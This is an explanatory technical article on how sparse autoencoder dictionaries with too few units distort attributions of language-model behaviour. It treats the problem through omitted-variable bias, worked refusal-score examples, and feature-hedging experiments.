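# How missing concepts distort explanations of model behaviour built on too-small dictionaries

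## Concepts, dictionaries and attributions

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine-learning model computes its output from its input. One of the most common methods rewrites the model's internal state on a given input as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. The list is called a dictionary, and its entries are called units. Ideally, each unit stands for one concept, such as French text, the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a program. A researcher can then attribute a model's refusal of a request, for example, to particular units.

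An explanation built on a dictionary can include only the concepts in that dictionary, which are usually fewer than the concepts the model uses. A missing concept still affects the model's behaviour, and its effect can be wrongly attributed to a unit that stands for something else. The same problem occurs in regression, where leaving out one cause changes the estimated effects of the causes that remain. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

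### Activations, and how much fits into them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Between two layers, the model's state at a token is a list of numbers called the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model used in many dictionary experiments, the list has 2,304 entries, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). Geometrically, the activation is an arrow in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

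Most work on dictionaries starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that an activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions with one direction per concept. In the form that Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give it, with the letters changed slightly,

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j\, a_j ,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $a_j$ the direction of concept $j$, and $z_j$ the strength with which that concept is present. On a text without dogs, the $z$ for "dog" is zero. A concept, in the sense that matters for explaining behaviour, is a property of the input or of the model's own state that the model represents internally and that can affect its output.

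A space of 2,304 dimensions can represent many more than 2,304 concepts, even though it has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, because most concepts are absent from most texts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest example, in which two concepts share a single number. Each concept is either present (1) or absent (0), and the stored number is the first value minus the second. A positive number is read as the first concept, a negative number as the second, and zero as neither. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each concept occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, both occur together in one out of ten thousand, and this readout captures about 99% of the variance of each concept. A purely linear readout of the same number never captures more than half.

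Three concepts fit into a plane in a similar way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, it can be read back exactly, provided the readout sets negative values to zero. The three vectors sum to zero when all the concepts are active at equal strength.

Researchers call this sharing of dimensions superposition. Garg and colleagues proved how many concepts can share a space this way. Suppose at most $k$ concepts are active at once, each with strength at most 1, and the inner product of any two concept directions is less than $\epsilon/k$ in size. A readout along one direction then picks up less than $\epsilon$ of interference from all the others. Because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, on the order of $k^2 \log M$ dimensions (for a fixed $\epsilon$) are enough to fit $M$ such directions. The number of concepts that fit therefore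 grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as long as few are active together. The proof doesn't establish how much of this capacity a trained model uses, which is an empirical question.

### The sparse autoencoder

A researcher can record $x$ but sees neither the directions $a_j$ nor the strengths $z_j$. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that estimates both from a large sample of activations, without labels. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of open dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, it consists of two equations:

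$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first is the encoder. Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one unit, and its dot product with $x$ measures how far the activation points along that row. The encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts this value, and the function $\sigma$ sets it to zero unless it is large enough. The result, $f_i(x)$, is the activation of unit $i$, which is zero for most units on most inputs.

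The decoder reconstructs the activation $x$ from the unit activations. Each column $w_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one unit. The decoder sums these directions, weighted by the unit activations, and adds a bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, which is the same for every input, to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

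Training adjusts all these numbers to make the squared length of $e$ small while keeping few units active. The limit on active units is needed because when a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, its directions can generally be combined in infinitely many ways to give the same activation, and nothing else would favour one of them. To impose this limit, McDougall and colleagues penalise the number of active units. Other designs penalise the sum of the unit activations or keep only a fixed number of the largest ones. The average number of units active on one input is the dictionary's L0, and the total number of units is its width.

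This procedure does not refer to concepts. A person or another language model labels each unit afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active. Many papers call both the units and the model's own concepts "features", which makes it easy to forget that the units are estimates of the concepts. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the model's concepts.

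### Two senses of "complete"

In signal processing, a dictionary is overcomplete if it has more units than the data have dimensions. Modern dictionaries far exceed this threshold. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 units on Gemma-2-2B, or 32 per dimension, and of 131,072 units on the larger Llama-3-8B.

The other standard for a dictionary's size is the number of concepts, and by that standard the same dictionary may be far too small. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) use both standards in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Their dictionaries have more units than the model has dimensions, but they call a dictionary undersized when it has fewer units than the model has concepts. Suppose a model has 100 dimensions and 3,200 concepts, and its dictionary has 1,000 units. The dictionary would be ten times overcomplete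 and still lack units for at least 2,200 concepts. A dictionary with fewer units than concepts is undercomplete, and the distortions that matter for explanation come from this shortage.

Researchers choose a dictionary's width before training, as Shi and colleagues stress, while the number of concepts is unknown. Budget and convenience influence the choice. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries come in widths from about 16,000 to about a million units, with L0 targets between 10 and 150. On its page for one set, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google generally recommends a width of about 64,000 or 256,000 units and an L0 between 30 and 60. A researcher who follows this advice therefore uses a smaller dictionary than the largest one available.

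A dictionary can also miss concepts when it has enough units for all of them, and its reconstruction score may not reveal the omission. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four designs of sparse autoencoder with exactly 3,200 units. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the designs found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth found 43%. All four reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would look respectable to someone who didn't know the true directions. When every concept was equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of the directions and the other three almost none.

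### What the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries missed

The best-known evidence of a shortage in a real model comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that the model's developer, Anthropic, published in May 2024 and posted to arXiv only in 2026. The researchers trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million units, on activations from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance.

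The nominal widths overstate how many working units the dictionaries contain. By the end of training, many units did not activate at all over a sample of ten million tokens. These dead units made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, leaving roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million live units.

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had a unit by giving the model a short phrase naming each concept and taking the five units most active on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each unit, and a human rater judged whether any explanation picked out the concept specifically. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had units for only about 60% of the boroughs.

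The more often a concept's name occurred in the training data, the more likely it was to have a unit. The team tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a unit, and rarely mentioned ones mostly did not. In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a unit passed one half at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live units. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live units for an even chance of having a unit, around 80 times as many as the largest one had.

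The rule is rough, partly because the team counted mentions by searching for the name as a separate word, so the count for the element lead included every other sense of "lead". The dictionaries were also trained on text much like the model's own training text, so the study could not separate the effects of a concept's frequency in each. A rare concept may lack a unit because it appeared too rarely in the dictionary's training text, or because the model represents it only faintly.

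The borough figure also needs careful interpretation. Looking at only the five most active units can miss a weaker one that does represent the borough, while the raters accepted explanations that merely singled out the concept within a wider group. A more fundamental problem is that a model may identify a place by combining broader concepts. In the study's example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to identify New York City. The missing unit may then correspond to no separate direction in the model. The boroughs show that the model has information for which the dictionary has no unit, but they show that the dictionary has too few units for the model's directions only if the model has directions for those boroughs.

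Still, Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the concepts in the model. They had no estimate of the total, and expected that collecting every concept, in all layers, would take much more computation than training the model had. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) cited the Sonnet result and wrote that dictionaries for language models are almost certainly narrower than the number of underlying concepts. They argued that parts of the missing concepts then mix into the units that remain. Nobody has measured the shortage by counting the concepts in a large model, and some researchers doubt that there is a fixed number to count, because broad units split into narrower ones as width grows and specific units absorb cases from general ones. But very wide dictionaries still miss things that their models have demonstrably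 learned, and most researchers in the field treat the shortage as normal.

### Two ways of giving credit

A dictionary becomes an explanation of behaviour when someone assigns credit to its units, and there are two quite different grounds for doing so.

Observational attribution credits a unit because its activation varies with the behaviour across inputs, and it involves no change to the model's internals. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests and refuses 200 of them. A unit labelled "weapons" is active on 190 requests, and the model refuses 150 of those. It refuses 50 of the other 810. The refusal rate is therefore 79% when the unit is active and 6% when it is not. A regression of refusal on the unit, coded as on or off, gives the difference, 0.73, as its coefficient.

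Intervention attribution credits a unit when changing it changes the output. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The right answer is Sacramento, and the model's most likely wrong answer of the same form was Albany. They set one unit at a time to zero, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how far the score of "Sacramento" fell relative to "Albany". The five units with the largest effect represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

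Running the model once for every active unit is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect from a gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the score difference with respect to the activation, that is, the rate at which the difference changes as each number in $x$ changes. The estimated credit of unit $i$ is

$$A_i = f_i(x)\,(g \cdot w_i),$$

its activation times the effect of a small step along its direction. In the case studies of Templeton and colleagues, these estimates and the measured effects had a correlation of 0.8.

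Activation strength was a much worse guide. The Lakers unit was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California unit the 97th. When the researchers changed the question to who the team's biggest rival was, the Bryant and Lakers units kept their large effects while the California and Los Angeles units lost theirs, as expected if the method measures relevance to the answer. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method mostly found units tied to the wording of the input or the output.

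A neuron can be an excellent sign that text is in French and still contribute almost nothing to how the model handles it. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Wes Gurnee and others on single neurons that detect French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

Both methods hand out credit only to units that exist. For the gradient estimate, a little algebra gives the complete list of places where the effect of a missing concept can go. The activation is a sum over the model's concepts, and it is also the reconstruction plus the reconstruction error, so

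$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j\,(g \cdot a_j) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,(g \cdot w_i) \;+\; g \cdot b_{\text{dec}} \;+\; g \cdot e ,$$

where $m$ is the width. The left side contains every concept, including those the dictionary lacks. The right side contains the units, the constant bias and the error, and the totals must agree.

The same problem arises with the refusals, even though no gradients are involved. Perhaps the model refuses when a user seems to intend harm, the dictionary has no unit for that intention, and users who reveal it tend to mention weapons. The "weapons" unit would then have its coefficient of 0.73 even if weapons themselves had no influence on the model, because the effect of the missing concept would be attributed to it.

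## What omitted variables do to a regression

A regression that omits the user's intent can wrongly attribute some of intent's effect on refusal to mentions of weapons. The size of this error depends on how strongly intent affects refusal and how closely mentions of weapons correlate with intent. Econometrics has an exact formula for the error, which holds for any number of included and omitted variables.

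### The long regression and the short one

Suppose an outcome $y$ depends on some variables $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$ that a researcher has measured and on others, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_q)$, that the researcher has not:

$$y = \alpha + x^\top \beta + z^\top \gamma + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the true effects, so that $\beta_i$ is the change in $y$ when $x_i$ rises by one and everything else stays the same. The term $\varepsilon$ averages zero and is uncorrelated with all the variables. Without data on $z$, the researcher can fit only

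$$y = a + x^\top b + u .$$

In *A Course in Econometrics* (1991), Arthur Goldberger called the first equation the long regression and the second the short regression. Least squares chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize the average of $u^2$.

Relating $b$ to $\beta$ takes one more regression, of each omitted variable on all the included ones together:

$$z = d + G^\top x + r, \qquad G = \mathrm{Var}(x)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, z).$$

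The entry $G_{ij}$ is an allocation coefficient, the weight with which the short regression attributes the omitted variable $z_j$ to the included variable $x_i$. The remainder $r$ is the part of $z$ that no weighted sum of the included variables reproduces. The regression of $z$ on the included variables only describes which variables occur together, so the allocation coefficient between weapons and harmful intent can be large even if neither causes the other.

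Substituting for $z$ in the long regression gives

$$y = (\alpha + d^\top\gamma) + x^\top(\beta + G\gamma) + (r^\top\gamma + \varepsilon).$$

The last bracket averages zero and is uncorrelated with every included variable. Only the least-squares fit has an error term with both properties (provided no included variable is an exact combination of the others), so this equation must be the short regression. Its coefficients are therefore

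$$b = \beta + G\gamma .$$

The effect of each omitted variable $z_j$ splits into three parts. One part, $G_{ij}\gamma_j$, is added to the coefficient of each included variable $x_i$. Another, $d_j\gamma_j$, is added to the intercept. If the included variables have mean zero, $d_j$ is the mean of $z_j$. The rest, $r_j\gamma_j$, is added to the residual.

With one included and one omitted variable, the bias is the product of two numbers, so their signs determine its sign. *The financial protection effect of Ghana National Health Insurance Scheme*, which estimates how much health insurance reduces out-of-pocket spending on care, gives an example in an appendix. If people in poor health are more likely to be insured and also spend more, omitting health from the regression adds a positive bias to a negative effect, and insurance appears to protect people less than it does. Omitting a variable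 that is negatively related to both insurance and spending also adds a positive bias, since the product of two negative numbers is positive.

### A refusal score without the intent

Suppose a model's tendency to refuse a request is a score equal to 3 times "harmful intent" plus 0 times "mentions a weapon", where each variable is 1 if the request has that property and 0 otherwise. Of the requests that mention a weapon, 40% have harmful intent, compared with 5% of the others. A researcher records each request's score and whether it mentions a weapon, but has no measure of intent.

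In a sample of 1,000 requests, of which 100 mention a weapon, the short regression gives these results:

| Request | Number | Score | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, harmful intent | 40 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Weapon, no harmful intent | 60 | 0 | 1.20 | −1.20 |
| No weapon, harmful intent | 45 | 3 | 0.15 | 2.85 |
| No weapon, no harmful intent | 855 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

The average score is 1.20 with a weapon and 0.15 without one, so the weapon variable has a coefficient of 1.05. The formula gives the same number. The allocation coefficient is $0.40 - 0.05 = 0.35$, the true effect of intent is 3, and $3 \times 0.35 = 1.05$. The intercept of 0.15 also comes from intent, which is present in 5% of weapon-free requests ($3 \times 0.05 = 0.15$).

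Most of the variation that intent causes ends up in the residual. The weapon variable accounts for only 14% of the variance of the score. Its coefficient should be zero, and the weak fit does not limit how far the estimate is from zero.

Omitting a variable can also reverse a coefficient's sign. Suppose that mentioning a weapon actually lowered the score by 0.5, perhaps because the model treats most such requests as questions about history. The short regression would then give $-0.5 + 1.05 = 0.55$, and the researcher would conclude that mentioning a weapon makes the model more likely to refuse. Masten and Poirier (2022) show that, on one widely reported measure of robustness, flipping a coefficient's sign can take much less omitted influence than bringing the coefficient to zero.

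In the textbook chapter *Estimating the Regression Model by Least Squares*, Greene gives a real example, regressing the logarithm of gasoline consumption per person on the logarithm of gasoline's price with data for 1953 to 2004. The price coefficient is +0.299, as if people bought more gasoline when it became more expensive. But incomes rose along with prices over the period, and richer people buy more gasoline. When the regression includes income, the price coefficient becomes −0.169 and the income coefficient is 0.966. These coefficients imply an allocation coefficient of about 0.485, because $-0.169 + 0.966 \times 0.485 \approx 0.299$, which means that incomes were on average about half a percent higher for every percent by which the price was higher.

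### Several included variables

In both examples the regression has a single included variable, and the direction of the bias is easy to work out. With more of them, Greene points out, the signs depend on partial correlations, which can differ from the simple ones. Let $\tilde{x}_i$ be what is left of $x_i$ after subtracting the part that the other included variables predict. The allocation coefficient for an omitted variable $z$ is then

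$$G_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z, \tilde{x}_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{x}_i)} .$$

Suppose the researcher adds a variable for whether the request names a target. All variables are measured in standard deviations, and harmful intent has a correlation of 0.3 with weapons and 0.6 with targets. If the correlation between weapons and targets is 0.5, the allocation coefficient for weapons is exactly zero, and all the credit for intent's effect goes to targets. If it is 0.7, the allocation coefficients are about −0.24 for weapons and 0.76 for targets. Weapons would then seem to make refusal less likely, although they have no effect on it and are positively correlated with intent, which makes it more likely.

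Conversely, an included variable that has no correlation with intent can still absorb part of its effect if it is correlated with another included variable that does correlate with intent. So checking an omitted variable's correlation with each included variable separately doesn't show which of them will absorb its effect.

### Why the residuals do not reveal the omission

A natural check is to see whether the residuals still vary with the weapon variable. They never do. If they did, a small change in the coefficient would make the squared residuals smaller, and the fit would not be the least-squares fit. Setting the derivative of the average squared residual with respect to $b_i$ to zero gives

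$$\mathrm{E}[x_i\,u] = 0$$

for every included variable. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, stress that such conditions are consequences of least squares and that no assumption about the data goes into them. The table shows the same thing. Among the requests with a weapon, forty residuals of 1.80 and sixty of −1.20 add up to zero, and the residuals of the other 900 requests also add up to zero.

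The weapon coefficient would be correct if everything else that affects the score were uncorrelated with weapons. Here, everything else is 3 times intent, which is strongly correlated with weapons. The researcher never observes this quantity, only the residuals left after the regression has attributed the correlated part to the weapon variable. The residuals are therefore uncorrelated with weapons even though the assumption is false.

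In the example, the residuals take two very different values within each group, which suggests that something important is missing. But they don't show whether the missing variable has distorted the weapon coefficient. Suppose that in a second model intent plays no part, and mentioning a weapon by itself raises the chance of a score of 3 from 5% to 40%. The weapon variable and the scores would have the same joint distribution as before, and the residuals would be the same too, so no test that uses only weapons and scores can tell the two models apart. Yet the true average effect of mentioning a weapon is 1.05 in the second model and zero in the first.

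Buja and colleagues cite a result by the statistician Enno Mammen which implies, roughly, that when a regression has many variables, its residuals tend to match the fitted model's assumptions about the errors, whatever the true errors look like. A plot of the residuals may therefore look reassuring only because the regression has many variables.

### Adding some of the missing variables

The usual remedy is to include every variable that might matter. If the researcher can include all of them, the bias disappears. Including more of them, but not all, does not necessarily reduce the bias, as the political scientist Kevin Clarke showed in *The Phantom Menace* (2005).

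The total bias in one coefficient is a sum with one term for each omitted variable, and terms of opposite sign offset each other. Suppose the refusal score also falls by 2 when the user asks for fiction. This is the case in 45% of the requests that mention a weapon and 5% of the others, and fiction is unrelated to harmful intent within each of those two groups. With both variables left out, the weapon coefficient is

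$$3 \times 0.35 - 2 \times 0.40 = 1.05 - 0.80 = 0.25 ,$$

which is fairly close to the true value of zero. If the researcher now adds fiction to the regression, the coefficient rises to 1.05. If the researcher adds intent instead, it becomes −0.80. Each variable belongs in the regression, and adding either one alone makes the error at least three times as large. Only adding both brings it to zero.

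Adding a variable that has no effect on refusal can still make the estimate worse. Suppose half the variance in weapon mentions comes from whether a request was sent from a gaming site, which is unrelated to intent and does not affect the score. Adding the gaming variable to the original regression halves the denominator of the allocation coefficient and leaves the numerator unchanged, so the weapon coefficient doubles from 1.05 to 2.10. The coefficient is now estimated only from the remaining variation in weapon mentions, which still includes all the variation related to intent.

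In *Return of the Phantom Menace* (2009), Clarke extended the argument from least squares to generalized linear models, which include the logistic regressions often used for yes-or-no outcomes. Clarke, Kenkel and Rueda (2016) examined actual data and found that the conditions under which adding a relevant variable increases the bias are not rare. They also found that two common checks, balance tests and sensitivity analysis, do not protect against the problem.

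Critics have mostly disputed a different part of Clarke's argument. Vance and Ritter (2012), in *The Phantom Menace of Omitted Variables. A Comment*, disputed the claim that adding a variable can only raise the variance of the coefficient of interest or leave it unchanged. They showed that an added variable can also lower this variance by explaining some of the noise in the outcome, and thought this could be reason enough to include a relevant variable. Clarke (2012), in *More Phantom Than Menace*, replied that such a gain is unlikely and that the trade-offs are too large. The exchange concerns precision, so the result about bias does not depend on who is right.

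That result shows only that adding an omitted variable is not guaranteed to reduce the total bias. How often it makes the bias worse depends on the sizes and signs of the individual biases. If one omitted variable dominates, including it helps. If many omitted variables each contribute a small bias that is as likely to be positive as negative, independently of the others, then including one of them makes the total worse almost half the time, whenever the bias it removes was offsetting the rest. The researcher can then expect a little progress on average, but not a steady approach to the true value.

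### What the estimates converge to

More data of the same kind does not help either. With 1,000 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the weapon coefficient runs from about 0.76 to 1.34. With 100,000 requests, it runs from 1.02 to 1.08. Both intervals exclude the true effect of zero, so the larger sample makes the researcher more confident in a wrong estimate.

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gave the general theory. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Its classical justification assumes that the model can describe the process that generated the data. White asked whether the estimates still converge when this assumption fails, and whether their limit means anything. The statisticians Robert Berk and Peter Huber had already studied the convergence question in the 1960s.

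The estimates do converge under fairly mild conditions. If $f$ is the true probability density of the outcome and $g_\theta$ the one that the model assigns with parameters $\theta$, the limit is

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathrm{E}\big[\log f(y \mid x) - \log g_\theta(y \mid x)\big] .$$

The quantity in the expectation measures how much less probable the outcome is under the model than under the truth. Economists call $\theta^*$ the pseudo-true value. It gives the wrong model's best approximation to the truth, where "best" means the smallest average of this quantity over the data at hand. For a linear model with normally distributed errors of constant variance, minimising this average is the same as minimising the average squared error. The pseudo-true coefficients are then those of the short regression, $\beta + G\gamma$, and in the refusal example the pseudo-true value is 1.05.

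The estimate converges to a limit, but White concluded that it "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". Someone who wants to predict scores for further requests of the same kind, knowing only whether they mention a weapon, can do no better than to predict 1.05 more for those that do. But they would be wrong to advise users to lower their scores by leaving out the word "rifle", because the score depends on an intent that the new wording does not change.

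White also showed that the standard tests are invalid when the model is wrong, and gave more general ones. His correction to the standard errors, which economists call the sandwich formula, is now widely used. In the sample of 1,000 requests, the usual formula gives the weapon coefficient a standard error of 0.08, and the sandwich formula gives 0.15. The second figure is the correct one, and the intervals above use it. But it measures uncertainty about the pseudo-true value, and the interval is still centred on 1.05.

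The gap between the two values would remain with unlimited data. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2024) assume that the researcher knows the distribution of the data perfectly. Even then, if nothing limits how wrong the model may be, any true value is compatible with any distribution, so the data carry no information about the true value. They then ask when a decision-maker should treat the pseudo-true value as the true one. Within the class of prior beliefs they study, this is reasonable for people who were already convinced that the model's error is negligible, and seemingly small changes to those beliefs can overturn the conclusion.

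A pseudo-true value also belongs to a particular body of data. Suppose the researcher takes the same model and runs the same regression on ordinary questions from a history course. Harmful intent is now present in 2% of the requests that mention a weapon and 1% of the others. The model still scores requests at 3 times intent and 0 times weapons, but the weapon coefficient is

$$3 \times (0.02 - 0.01) = 0.03 .$$

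The bias was 35 times as large on the first set of requests as on the second. If the true effect of weapons were −0.5, the researcher would find +0.55 on the first set and −0.47 on the second. Pooling the two sets doesn't remove the bias. With equal numbers of requests from each set and weapons equally common in both, a true effect of zero would give a coefficient of 0.54, and that figure depends on the proportions in which the sets are mixed.

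The change comes from how often weapons and intent occur together. Buja and colleagues describe another cause of the same kind of disagreement, in which two studies have the same average outcome for each value of $x$ but different distributions of $x$. Both studies find the same slope if the true relation is a straight line, but generally not if it is curved. For $y = x^2$, the best straight line has a slope of 1 when $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 when $x$ is spread evenly between 1 and 2. The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), defines misspecification as this dependence on the distribution of $x$.

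By that definition, the regression of refusal on weapons is well specified, because a straight line passes through the only two averages it has to fit, 1.20 and 0.15. A test for curvature would show no problem in either set of requests, even though the estimated effect of weapons is biased in both. Comparing the two sets is more informative. If the coefficient moves from 1.05 to 0.03 while the model stays the same, the regression has probably left out something that matters. Matching coefficients would be weaker evidence that nothing important is missing, because the allocation coefficient, and therefore the bias, may be the same in both sets.

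## The view that omitted concepts mix into the units that remain

According to Chanin and colleagues, leaving a concept out of a dictionary changes the directions of the remaining units, much as leaving a variable out of a regression changes the coefficients of the remaining variables. If the omitted concept tends to occur together with a concept that has a unit, training adds part of the omitted concept's direction to that unit. They call this "feature hedging". If harmful intent were the omitted concept, a "weapons" unit would point partly towards it, even if the unit's label mentioned only weapons.

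Proponents of this view think mixing requires only that the dictionary have fewer units than the model has concepts and that the omitted concepts correlate with the included ones. They expect nearly every concept in a language model to correlate with some others, so they think mixing is the norm.

### The decoder as a regression

Chanin and colleagues argue from experiments and the shape of the training loss. They do not derive the amount of mixing from regression, but the omitted-variable formula applies directly to a sparse autoencoder's decoder because the decoder is a regression.

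Split the model's concepts into those that have a unit, with directions $A_I$ and strengths $z_I$, and those that do not, with directions $A_O$ and strengths $z_O$:

$$x = A_I z_I + A_O z_O .$$

Suppose the encoder works perfectly, so that each unit's activation equals the strength of its concept and $f(x) = z_I$. Training still has to find the unit directions $W$ and the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ that make the average squared error smallest. This is a least-squares regression of the model's activation on the unit activations. As before, regress the omitted concepts on all the included ones, $z_O = d + G^\top z_I + r$, and substitute:

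$$x = A_O d + (A_I + A_O G^\top)\, z_I + A_O r .$$

The remainder $r$ averages zero and is uncorrelated with $z_I$, so the least-squares decoder must be

$$W = A_I + A_O G^\top , \qquad b_{\text{dec}} = A_O d , \qquad e = A_O r .$$

For a single unit, this means

$$w_i = a_i + \sum_{j \,\in\, O} G_{ij}\, a_j .$$

Each unit's direction contains every omitted concept, in proportion to that concept's allocation coefficient for the unit. The intercepts go into the decoder bias, and the part of the omitted concepts that can't be predicted from the included ones goes into the reconstruction error.

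In the refusal example, the allocation coefficient is 0.35, so the direction of the weapons unit is $a_{\text{weapon}} + 0.35\,a_{\text{intent}}$, and the bias contains $0.05\,a_{\text{intent}}$. Whenever a request mentions a weapon, the reconstruction contains intent at a strength of 0.40, which is intent's average strength on such requests, although the true strength is always 0 or 1. Compared with leaving intent out, this still lowers the average squared error along the intent direction on these requests from 0.40 to 0.24.

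The share depends on the text used to train the dictionary. The allocation coefficient is only 0.01 on the history questions, so a dictionary trained on those questions for the same model would have almost nothing else mixed into its weapons unit.

Dorrell (2026) derived a version of the regression step in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. For any given unit activations, the best decoder is a ridge regression of the model's activations on them. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, which in this case comes from the sparsity penalty. With only one unit, the penalty shrinks the direction without changing the proportions of its parts.

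The same argument applies when the encoder is imperfect. Each unit's direction is then a weighted sum of the directions of all the model's concepts, and the weights come from regressing every concept on the unit activations. Concepts that have units can therefore mix with one another too.

Shares that are too small to notice individually may still add up. Suppose a unit contains 1,000 omitted concepts with a share of 0.02 each, and all the directions are perpendicular. Together they add a component of length 0.63 to the unit's own concept, which has length 1. This lowers the cosine between the unit and its concept to 0.85. Someone reading the passages that activate the unit most might still see only one concept. Chanin and colleagues expect mixing in language models to look like noise in every unit.

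### One unit and two concepts

To isolate the effect, Chanin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with a single unit on artificial activations built from two concepts. The concepts had perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, and each had strength 1 when present. The unit mainly represented the first concept, which was present in 25% of the inputs. The researchers then varied how often the second, omitted concept occurred with and without the first. The predictions below come from the decoder formula.

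| Relation of the omitted concept to the included one | Frequency with / without the included concept | Predicted share in the unit | Predicted amount in the bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% / 20% | 0 | 0.20 | Clean unit, 0.2 in the bias |
| Child | 20% / 0% | 0.20 | 0 | Share of about a quarter |
| Positively correlated | 20% / 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | Positive share if the sparsity penalty is low |
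| Negatively correlated | 10% / 20% | −0.10 | 0.20 | Negative share |

A child is a concept that occurs only when a broader concept, its parent, is present, as "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog". The child's share in the experiment is somewhat larger than the predicted 0.20 because the formula assumes a fixed encoder, whereas the encoder also adapts during training.

Suppose the encoder and the decoder use the same direction $w$, with length 1 and no bias. The unit's activation is $w \cdot x$, the reconstruction is $(w \cdot x)\,w$, and the squared error is $\|x\|^2 - (w \cdot x)^2$. The best direction therefore makes the average of $(w \cdot x)^2$ as large as possible. It is the top eigenvector of the matrix that records how often each concept occurs and how often both occur together. The parent is present in 25% of the inputs and the child in 5%, always with the parent. Dividing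 by 0.25 gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose top eigenvector is proportional to $(1,\ 0.236)$. If the bias can adjust too, the share rises to 0.251, very close to the reported quarter.

The share grows because the unit's activation is now about 24% higher when the child is present than when the parent occurs alone. The reconstruction therefore contains more of the child on the inputs where the child occurs, so a larger share lowers the error. The effect is much stronger in the weapons example, where the best share of intent is 0.82 instead of 0.35 with one unit, directions of equal length and no sparsity penalty. Intent is almost as common as weapons there, and the unit lowers the error most by responding to both.

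Mixing therefore affects the encoder as well as the decoder, which matters for observational attribution. In the regression of refusal on weapons, the researcher knew which requests mentioned a weapon. But the activation of a mixed weapons unit partly measures intent, so its correlation with refusal would reflect intent even among requests that all mention a weapon.

The shortage of units causes the mixing in these experiments. When Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries with two units on the correlated concepts, each unit matched its concept, whether the correlation was positive or negative. With a parent concept and a child concept, adding a second unit causes a different problem called absorption, in which the parent's unit fails to fire on cases that the child's unit covers.

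### When a sparsity penalty prevents mixing

The sparsity penalty makes a difference only when the two concepts are positively correlated and each can occur without the other. Chanin and colleagues found clear mixing with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and none with 0.1. If the encoder responds to the omitted concept, the unit is active whenever either concept is present, which is 32.5% of inputs instead of 25%. With a large enough penalty, this extra activity adds more to the loss than it removes by improving reconstruction. Even when the encoder no longer responds to the omitted concept, the decoder formula would still leave a 0.1 share of that concept in the unit's direction, so the formula doesn't fully account for the reported absence of mixing.

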